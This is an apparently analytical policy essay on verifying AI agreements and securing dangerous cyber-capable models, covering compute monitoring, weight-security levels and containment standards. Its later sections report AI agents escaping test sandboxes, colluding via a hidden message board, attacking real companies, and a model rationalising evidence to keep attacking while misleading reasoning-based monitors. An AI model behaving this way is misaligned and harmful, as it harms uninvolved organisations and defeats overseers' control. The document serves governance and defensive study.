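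The owner would have to register the model before seeing the test, because otherwise the owner could train the model to fail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that enforce rules on AI chips, gives this risk as a reason to keep test content secret from developers. But a state is unlikely to accept a test it knows nothing about. The two sides could agree on the type of network, the tools and the budget, and let the inspectors build a new network of that type in secret. They could start from Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab's open cyber range, described in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), because both sides can examine it.

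The test would then be run on the model inside a sealed facility. Trask and colleagues demonstrated a small version in November 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory and sign a statement of what software is running. Google and the outside testers each checked that statement before sending in their secrets, and the process lets code run only after both sides approve it. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, brought unpublished prompts about dangers including cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set. The design kept the prompts secret from Google and the model's weights secret from the testers. An earlier trial in 2024, with Britain's AISI and Anthropic, used GPT-2, an old, public model, and tested it on five rows of a biology dataset.

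The 2026 pilot worked between organisations that already largely trusted each other. AVERI went ahead although it could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified the signed statement. An enclave protects secrets only if the chip's maker and the computer's operator don't collude. A Chinese inspector would have had to trust Google, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state, and Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks.

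The pilot also used a single AI chip and written prompts, whereas a leading model needs many chips and a test on a cyber range needs an agent that can run attack tools for hours. Trask and colleagues only speculate that their method could extend to cyber tests. These tests are also dangerous, because models have already broken into real systems from practice environments. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that testers should record enough network traffic to catch a model leaving its permitted area, but whoever reads those records learns how the model attacks. Testing in a building with no outside connection would reduce this conflict between safety and secrecy, but not remove it.

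Proper elicitation might also require the inspectors to retrain the model, which is hard to arrange when they aren't allowed to see it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could work inside a data centre both sides trust, or that the two states could jointly build an AI system to do the testing, but neither the data centre nor the AI system exists yet.

The facility would release only a pass or fail, meaning whether the model stayed below the agreed limit. One result reveals little about the weights, but ten can distinguish 1,024 different patterns of strength and weakness, so the states would have to limit the number of tests. A fail would also give a rival valuable intelligence by confirming that the other side has a model that can break into such networks. A pass alone would not show whether the model lacked the ability or was stopped by a missing file. The Google pilot protected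 secrets less strictly, since AVERI's staff read and graded the model's answers.

Afterwards the inspectors would have to check that the model in use is the one they tested. A secure chip could compute the fingerprint of the weights it is running and sign the result, which inspectors could then compare with the registered fingerprint. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this solved in principle but one to four years from being ready. Cryptographic methods can also check that an answer came from a particular model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one scheme in which two parties who disagree about a model's output narrow the dispute to one small step of the calculation, which is quick to check. But both parties need the full model, which a rival state would not hand over.

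Inspectors could repeat some of the tests on a commercial model through its public service and see whether the scores match, but they couldn't do that with a military model. The fingerprint also covers only the model's weights, so the owner could add better tools after the test and the fingerprint would still match.

All these checks work only on computers that the inspectors know about. A state could submit one model for testing and run a stronger one in a building it had never declared. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies could often spot a powerful hidden model from its effects on the economy or the armed forces, but they list cyber operations among the uses that may be hard to detect.

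## Can monitoring chips and data centres stand in for inspecting software?

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements would have inspectors monitor the chips a model runs on rather than its code. Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a model, and a large training run is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can stop a rival from buying the chips because very few places make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the best.

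Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the inspectors' job into four parts:

1. check that the chips really did the work their owner declared;
2. check that this work kept to the rules;
3. make sure that known data centres did no other large jobs;
4. make sure that nobody has a large data centre hidden.

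A state that intends to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so a verification system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would give every advanced AI chip an identity number and record its moves from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. It would show how many chips a state has and expose large shipments that match no declared data centre. Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no new science. A registry would reveal the size of a state's computing industry to its rivals, but Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than what the chips are doing. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

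The registry's main gap is unregistered chips. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, by one estimate, and inspectors would have to trace those as well as new ones. Customs records can help inspectors trace imports, but Wasil and colleagues note that a state could avoid those records by making its own chips or using old ones.

A location check tests whether a chip is where the registry puts it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The software version is feasible in the near term, and a rival learns only the chip's rough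 position. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none had been removed. They would also see the building's layout and security, and perhaps other equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore advises states not to put AI facilities beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. However, counting chips doesn't show what they compute. Ansari rates ordinary inspections as ready to use, but cites an assessment that the strictest kind, which would include cutting open sample chips and monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

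Satellites can search for undeclared data centres without a state's permission. Large data centres have cooling equipment and give off heat that shows up in infrared images. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that satellites can detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. That figure comes from a single analysis, which doesn't establish how small a site satellites could find. Researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power station. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than rely on finding secret buildings, partly because many small sites can now work together as one.

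### Finding out what the chips are doing

A power meter shows roughly how much computing a data centre is doing. AI training has a recognisable pattern of high power use for weeks, and Ansari reports that software has identified training jobs with 95 percent accuracy from power, network and chip readings. But the users of those computers were not trying to disguise their work. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and no published study reports how often they would cause false alarms.

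*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a state that tries to hide work. If inspectors only read the power meter and check the numerical precision of the declared calculations, they can put just a loose limit on how much extra work the chips might have done. One reason is that the energy an operation uses depends partly on the numbers in it. Inspectors could tighten the limit by examining the numbers the chips processed, but they would then be looking at the developer's data.

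Re-running part of the declared work gives stronger evidence. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, notes which data it used in between, and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each record so that it can't alter the records later without being detected. The inspectors choose a few stretches at random, run them again from the saved weights and check whether the results nearly match. They then add up the chip-hours the declared work needed, which is called compute accounting. If a state had 25,000 chips for 30 days, or 18 million chip-hours, and its declared work needed only 15 million, it would have to explain the other 3 million.

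The records needed for re-running include weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure, and from which neither can take the data. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that a developer might be able to fake the records of a run that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests to detect such fakes. Ansari classes the method as still requiring research.

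Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every data cable between the centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors could later pick some of the fingerprints, require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, and check there whether the work was allowed. A gateway device would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the labels on data packets. The aim is to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables. A small team could probably build a demonstration device in a few months.

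*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a larger system of this kind that engineers could fit to existing data centres. Its records could identify each pass of data through a model and so distinguish inference from training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the same paper, discusses what happens when the equipment reports an anomaly. A state could cheat with little risk if it could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and the agreement would soon collapse if its rival treated every malfunction as cheating. The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand how to investigate anomalies.

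Network limits would restrict the chips instead of recording their work. Thousands of chips that train one model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' requests need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. They think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code.

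Ansari is more sceptical, rating limits built into the chips as speculative and limits on the surrounding network as near-term. New training methods need far less communication. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones. A simpler objection for cyber weapons is that these limits are designed to allow inference, which is what an AI agent does when it attacks a network.

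The last technical method is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it has run. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, which can then log every job. In principle, this gives inspectors a more detailed view than any other method while revealing only the answer to an agreed question. But the security is weak. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

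As in Google's pilot test, a state might also have to trust a rival's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Ansari argues that protection against tampering needn't be perfect. A state with a good laboratory could alter a few chips, but not thousands one by one, and inspectors who opened a random sample might find the damage. A hidden function added to the design or at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip would have it.

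Inspectors can also learn from people. Three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying, which need little new technology. A large training project involves many people who might talk, but a state needs only a few to run a finished model in secret.

### Where the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about existing chips. Harack and colleagues think that security features on some of today's leading chips could allow inspectors to cover an important part of the world's compute fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues expect those features to be hackable and would rather attach separate devices, which engineers can keep simple and both sides can examine. Baker and colleagues have the better evidence, since researchers have repeatedly broken such features. But they expect that states could get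 around the separate devices too, until much more research and testing has been done.

Estimates of the time needed also vary. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They thought the separate devices might take only months to design, build and deploy. They admit that many questions about cost and large-scale use remain open. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely count their own operations, and four more years for them to become common. If work had started in April 2026, the chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

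Ansari warns that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and that they depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. China is investing heavily to end its reliance on those companies, so monitoring chips might no longer work by the time the tools are ready.

The studies also differ on which data centres matter. The RAND paper covers work that needs thousands of chips for several months. The Oxford report assumes that developers will learn to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Scher and Thiergart likewise think a state might combine groups of about 5,000 chips for a secret training run.

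### Training a model compared with using it to attack

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, the level above which California's SB 53 applies, and that each chip performs an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The time needed is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

On 25,000 chips this takes about 116 days. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the simulated company in AISI's hardest test was $168. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $168 pays for at most 84 chip-hours, and probably fewer, because the price also covers the AI company's other costs. The electricity figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

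| | Training run | One attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | About 69 million | At most 84 |
| Chips | 25,000 for about 116 days | 5 or 6 for 15.4 hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | About $139 million | $168 |
| Electricity | 35 megawatts, enough for a small town | About 8 kilowatts, like a home car charger |

The training run uses as much compute as more than 800,000 attacks. Inspectors who check power, cables and chip counts have a fair chance of noticing the training run, and almost four months to do so. They would almost certainly miss an attack, which may run on an AI company's machines among other users' requests.

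A very large campaign could also escape notice. Ten thousand attacks in a month would take up to 840,000 chip-hours, or about 1,170 chips running continuously. That is well below the 10,000 H100s that satellite analysis has shown to be detectable, and below the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their system for. They expect small-scale use to disappear within the margins of error of power sensors. Attestation and network taps might still catch the campaign, because both record what the chips process, but only on chips that inspectors know about.

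Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful about monitoring data centres, but they are pessimistic about agreements on cyber weapons. They write that robust agreements on creating these weapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. The calculation suggests a partial exception for a weapon that depends on a newly trained leading model, since its owner can't easily hide the training. But once the model exists, monitoring compute reveals very little about whether anyone is using it to attack.

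### Why a fixed training threshold wears out

A rule on AI training needs a numerical threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Ansari, governments that use such thresholds rely on developers' figures and have no independent way to check them.

Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a run that takes 25,000 chips for 116 days today would take about 3,100 chips for the same time three years later. A compute threshold that now catches only the leading models would then miss new models that are just as capable. Governments could keep lowering it, but Ansari cites research showing that a threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would also disrupt many harmless academic and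 business projects.

Developers can also get around a threshold without new techniques. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For the model above, that would be fewer than 1,000 chips for a month, which might be enough to make a general model much better at hacking. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability while staying under the limit. A developer could also divide the work among several cloud companies. One analysis found that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

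Longer inference also weakens the training threshold, because it improves what a model can do after training has ended, as AISI's tests with larger token budgets showed. Two models on the same side of the threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can attack, depending on how much their users spend on inference.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes a model's uses at inference time, and the compute behind them, among the things states might verify. Ansari found in April 2026 that no comprehensive framework for governing inference existed yet, and *Beyond Training* offered a taxonomy of possible methods in September 2026. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside closely monitored data centres, so that inspectors know about every copy in use. This can't work for models that are open-weight or have already been stolen.

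### Better monitoring is also better spying

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that more accurate monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. A trade-off between transparency and security has limited earlier arms control, and the article argues that AI makes it worse. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in monitoring data is also good at extracting other secrets from the same data. Regular reports of total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers would be in a crisis. A rival could combine such data with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to guess when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI.

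Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences hands over less data, leaving its rival less sure that the first state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government then cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying. Better analysis can replace some of the missing data, but it also gives the first state a reason to hand over even less.

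The history of nuclear testing shows that deciding how much verification is enough is largely political. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist's calculation. An agreement on compute would raise similar questions, such as how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly.

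Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment should be designed to give inspectors the answer about compliance separately from everything else, rather than relying only on their promise to ignore what they see. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For a training limit, this might mean a device that reports once a month whether any run exceeded the threshold, and keeps the daily readings sealed. The designers would have to test how much a rival could work out by combining many such reports with each other and with other information.

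Work on minimal disclosure, which tries to reveal no more than a check requires, gives some grounds for hope. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced the leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, are also improving. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a registered model produced a whole piece of text. Others prove each step of training and combine the proofs into one certificate. A third kind proves that a trained model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation this takes doesn't grow with the length of training. These proofs still require a lot of computation, and fine-tuning is the easiest training to prove because only a small part of the model changes.

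None of this yet amounts to filterability between rival states. Daley considers it conjecture whether anyone can achieve that for leading AI data centres against a determined government, and safeguards on inspectors don't restrain a rival's spies. Checking a training limit is also easier than checking whether a model is attacking someone, which would require inspectors to know what its users asked and what it did in reply. For an army or an intelligence service, that information is the secret, so filtering would protect little.

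## How should dangerous models and their discoveries be secured?

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material already requires its members to guard nuclear material against theft in use, storage and transport. The strictest rules apply to the material most easily made into a bomb, such as two kilograms or more of plutonium. Each government guards its own stocks. The convention has no inspectors, though the International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to review a country's security on request.

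A similar duty for AI would not require any state to give up its models, and rivals might accept it because each would gain if the other kept its models away from criminals. But the theft of a model is harder to detect than the theft of plutonium. An owner can discover that plutonium is missing by weighing what remains, while copying a model's weights leaves the original file untouched. Unlike plutonium, a model can also get out without being stolen. In 2026, several AI models got out of their test environments and broke into real companies. A model's discoveries, such as unknown software flaws, can also be as dangerous as the model.

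### Five levels of protection for weights

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
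|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

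The lower security levels mostly require good ordinary security. At the higher levels, a developer keeps every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, gives very few people access to those systems and physically limits how fast data can leave them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

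AI is making the SL scale harder to apply, because the scale rates attackers by their expertise, time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks in AISI's hardest test cost a median of $168. An attacker with an SL2 budget may soon be able to carry out attacks that the scale assigns to an SL3 team, so the parties to a treaty that adopted the levels would have to revise them often.

Leading developers don't publicly state which security level they meet, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own machines. The companies' policies give a rough idea of their aims. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard, somewhere around SL3, meant to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's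 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could greatly help cyberattackers.

By April 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic did not say which RAND security level these changes achieved.

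In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into the company's internal systems during testing and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If models under test could do that, a capable state probably could too. The best-known outside review, by METR, investigated how the models behaved, but its scope excluded this later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's planned remedies.

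Securing the weights also doesn't protect what the staff know. RAND has extended its security levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. A rival who learns these insights can train a similar model on its own chips. A developer can lock weights in one place, but the insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### Who may use a restricted model?

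Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secure, attackers can do harm if the developer lets them use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release because, by its account, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Instead it offered access through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. The first users were 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). They used the model through hosted services, so they did not receive the weights.

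US government agencies and Britain's AISI also had access, and Anthropic later offered it to the European Union. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a similar way, to the European Commission and to security workers whose credentials it had checked. It calls this scheme trusted access. In September, OpenAI said that only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

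Trusted users often need a model with weaker safeguards, because defensive work involves writing and testing attacks. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without its cyber safeguards. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic was still writing the safety practices it wanted those partners to follow.

Chatham House, a London research institute, complained that these schemes exclude most of the world. Governments and central banks without access could come to depend on American firms for their security, and they can't prepare well for a danger they aren't allowed to study. The complaint is partly right. Nobody in the programme is likely to examine the software that a Kenyan bank or a Brazilian power company wrote for itself. But when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, every country that installs the fix benefits.

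The American government also influences who gets access to models, mostly out of public view. An executive order from early June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Other countries have no say in these decisions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty might similarly have to offer countries access to models for defense.

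### How models got out during tests

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to get onto the internet. They also used the service as a message board to share what they had found, although the agents were supposed to work alone.

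Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' servers for the answers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part directly, though earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

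OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, the staff who rebuilt it did not know about the board, and the tests resumed. The company later concluded that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

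Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases with a simpler cause, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The security firm Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software.

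At first Anthropic called these mostly operational failures, because the models kept saying they believed everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, when it also disclosed a fourth case. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the network was real, and the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A secure sandbox would have prevented all four cases, but the finding means developers can't count on a model to stop by itself when the sandbox fails.

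Meta's case also came from an error in the test set-up, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's case involved another badly configured test by Irregular, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the incident in late July and decided it did not have to tell the public.

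| Developer | Known damage | When the public learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and copied four private code repositories | 21 July, a day after OpenAI linked the attack to its models | Axios, OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude entered real systems in four cases; 15 systems installed its malicious package | 30 July for three cases, six days after Anthropic found them; September for the fourth | Anthropic |
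| Meta | A model hacked one company | 5 August | Reuters |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems, reportedly without taking data | September, after a newspaper report | Kerns |

Irregular's part in both the Anthropic and Google cases suggests that a treaty duty should cover outside testers as well as developers. The firm specialises in this field, and its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report on protecting weights, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. If such a firm can leave a connection open by mistake, even expert and well-meaning testers need a check before each test.

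### What a containment standard would require

An August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. Anthropic's current rules for outside testers could serve as a first draft of the containment requirements. By default, the test environment has no internet connection and can reach only the model under test, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and tells it to stop and report if it finds one.

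Other rules are meant to make a model less likely to leave the test environment. The tester confirms that each task has a solution, because models that are stuck tend to look for one outside the environment. The prompt lists the permitted targets and states limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic had earlier told Claude, incorrectly, that there was no internet access, which gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as fake. During the test, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside its limits.

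A monitor needs to watch the model's traffic because the model's written reasoning can mislead it. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 case, those that relied on the written reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

A standard should also state who must stop a test and how quickly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Developers would need to keep complete records too. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a batch containing the fourth case, from January. The affected companies that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions, so without records the intrusions might have gone undiscovered.

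Complete isolation is not always possible. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too. Before agreeing to such a test, Anthropic now wants to know whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its limits.

### Who should hear about a new flaw?

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and keeps quiet, often for up to 90 days, while the maker prepares a fix. The researcher then publishes the details, which puts pressure on slow companies and warns users. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime.

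Governments also find flaws, which they can use for spying or attacks. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Officials from several agencies weigh how many people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it is for intelligence. The rules favour disclosure but allow exceptions. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept. Britain has a similar process.

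The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends on others not finding it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders find 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws in a given year. That figure predates AI models that search for flaws. If many people can now run similar models on the same software, they will probably find the same flaws much sooner, so a government that keeps one secret puts its own citizens' computers at greater risk.

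Since September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a security flaw in its product to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours, usually long before a fix is ready. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Western security companies fear that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports to attack systems before anyone can fix the flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline, 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

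### When AI finds weaknesses in encryption

Coordinated disclosure works when one company can issue a fix. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that uses it, and fixing it means replacing the method everywhere, which takes years. Meanwhile, anyone who has recorded messages encrypted with it may be able to read them.

AI began to find such weaknesses in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both.

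It handled later findings very differently. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The models had not broken it, but the companies thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all three did. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause.

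The government's public warnings on 2 December differed in tone, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. The NSA alone wrote of "a significant threat", while three agencies reported in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies said they would switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected methods and will not publish how they found the weaknesses,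 according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had argued the day before that such research should not slow down. Her main argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) is that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought the timing was lucky because the world is already choosing new methods and AI can test them before everyone depends on them.

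The strongest reason for a pause is that nobody can steal results that don't exist. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do the same, perhaps in a country where the NSA has no influence. Goldwasser therefore seems right that the research should be done. The case for publishing methods before users have switched is weaker, but Goldwasser doesn't ask for that.

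The companies' secrecy puts other countries at a disadvantage. A bank in India, for example, can't tell which of its systems to replace first. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, learned of the weaknesses months before the bank knew they existed. Western critics object to China's reporting rule for the same reason, although the American companies reported voluntarily.

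### What could an outsider check?

Containment is the easiest of these duties to audit. An inspector could run a harmless program in the sandbox and check whether it can reach an outside server. The inspector would learn nothing about the model or the tasks. This check would have caught the open connections in Anthropic's tests, but not the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's models used.

Protection of weights is harder to check, because a full description of a developer's defences would help a thief. Some of those defences are physical, though, and an inspector could measure them from outside. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and the only cable leaving the building carries one megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take

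2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 2 million seconds ≈ 23 days

which gives the owner time to notice. The inspector has to check only the cable's speed and that there is no other way out. The method suits a research site better than a public service. A company that sends 100 million answers a day, at 4,000 bytes each, needs to send 400 gigabytes, and at that rate the same weights could leave in five days.

Inspectors could also work inside the company. Scher points to the full-time inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and suggests that AI could review a developer's code and report only violations. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR at least eight weeks, a wide range of records and permission for staff to share confidential information. Rivals are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that much access. A claim to meet SL5 is even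 harder to test, because the agencies able to test it properly are the ones SL5 is supposed to keep out.

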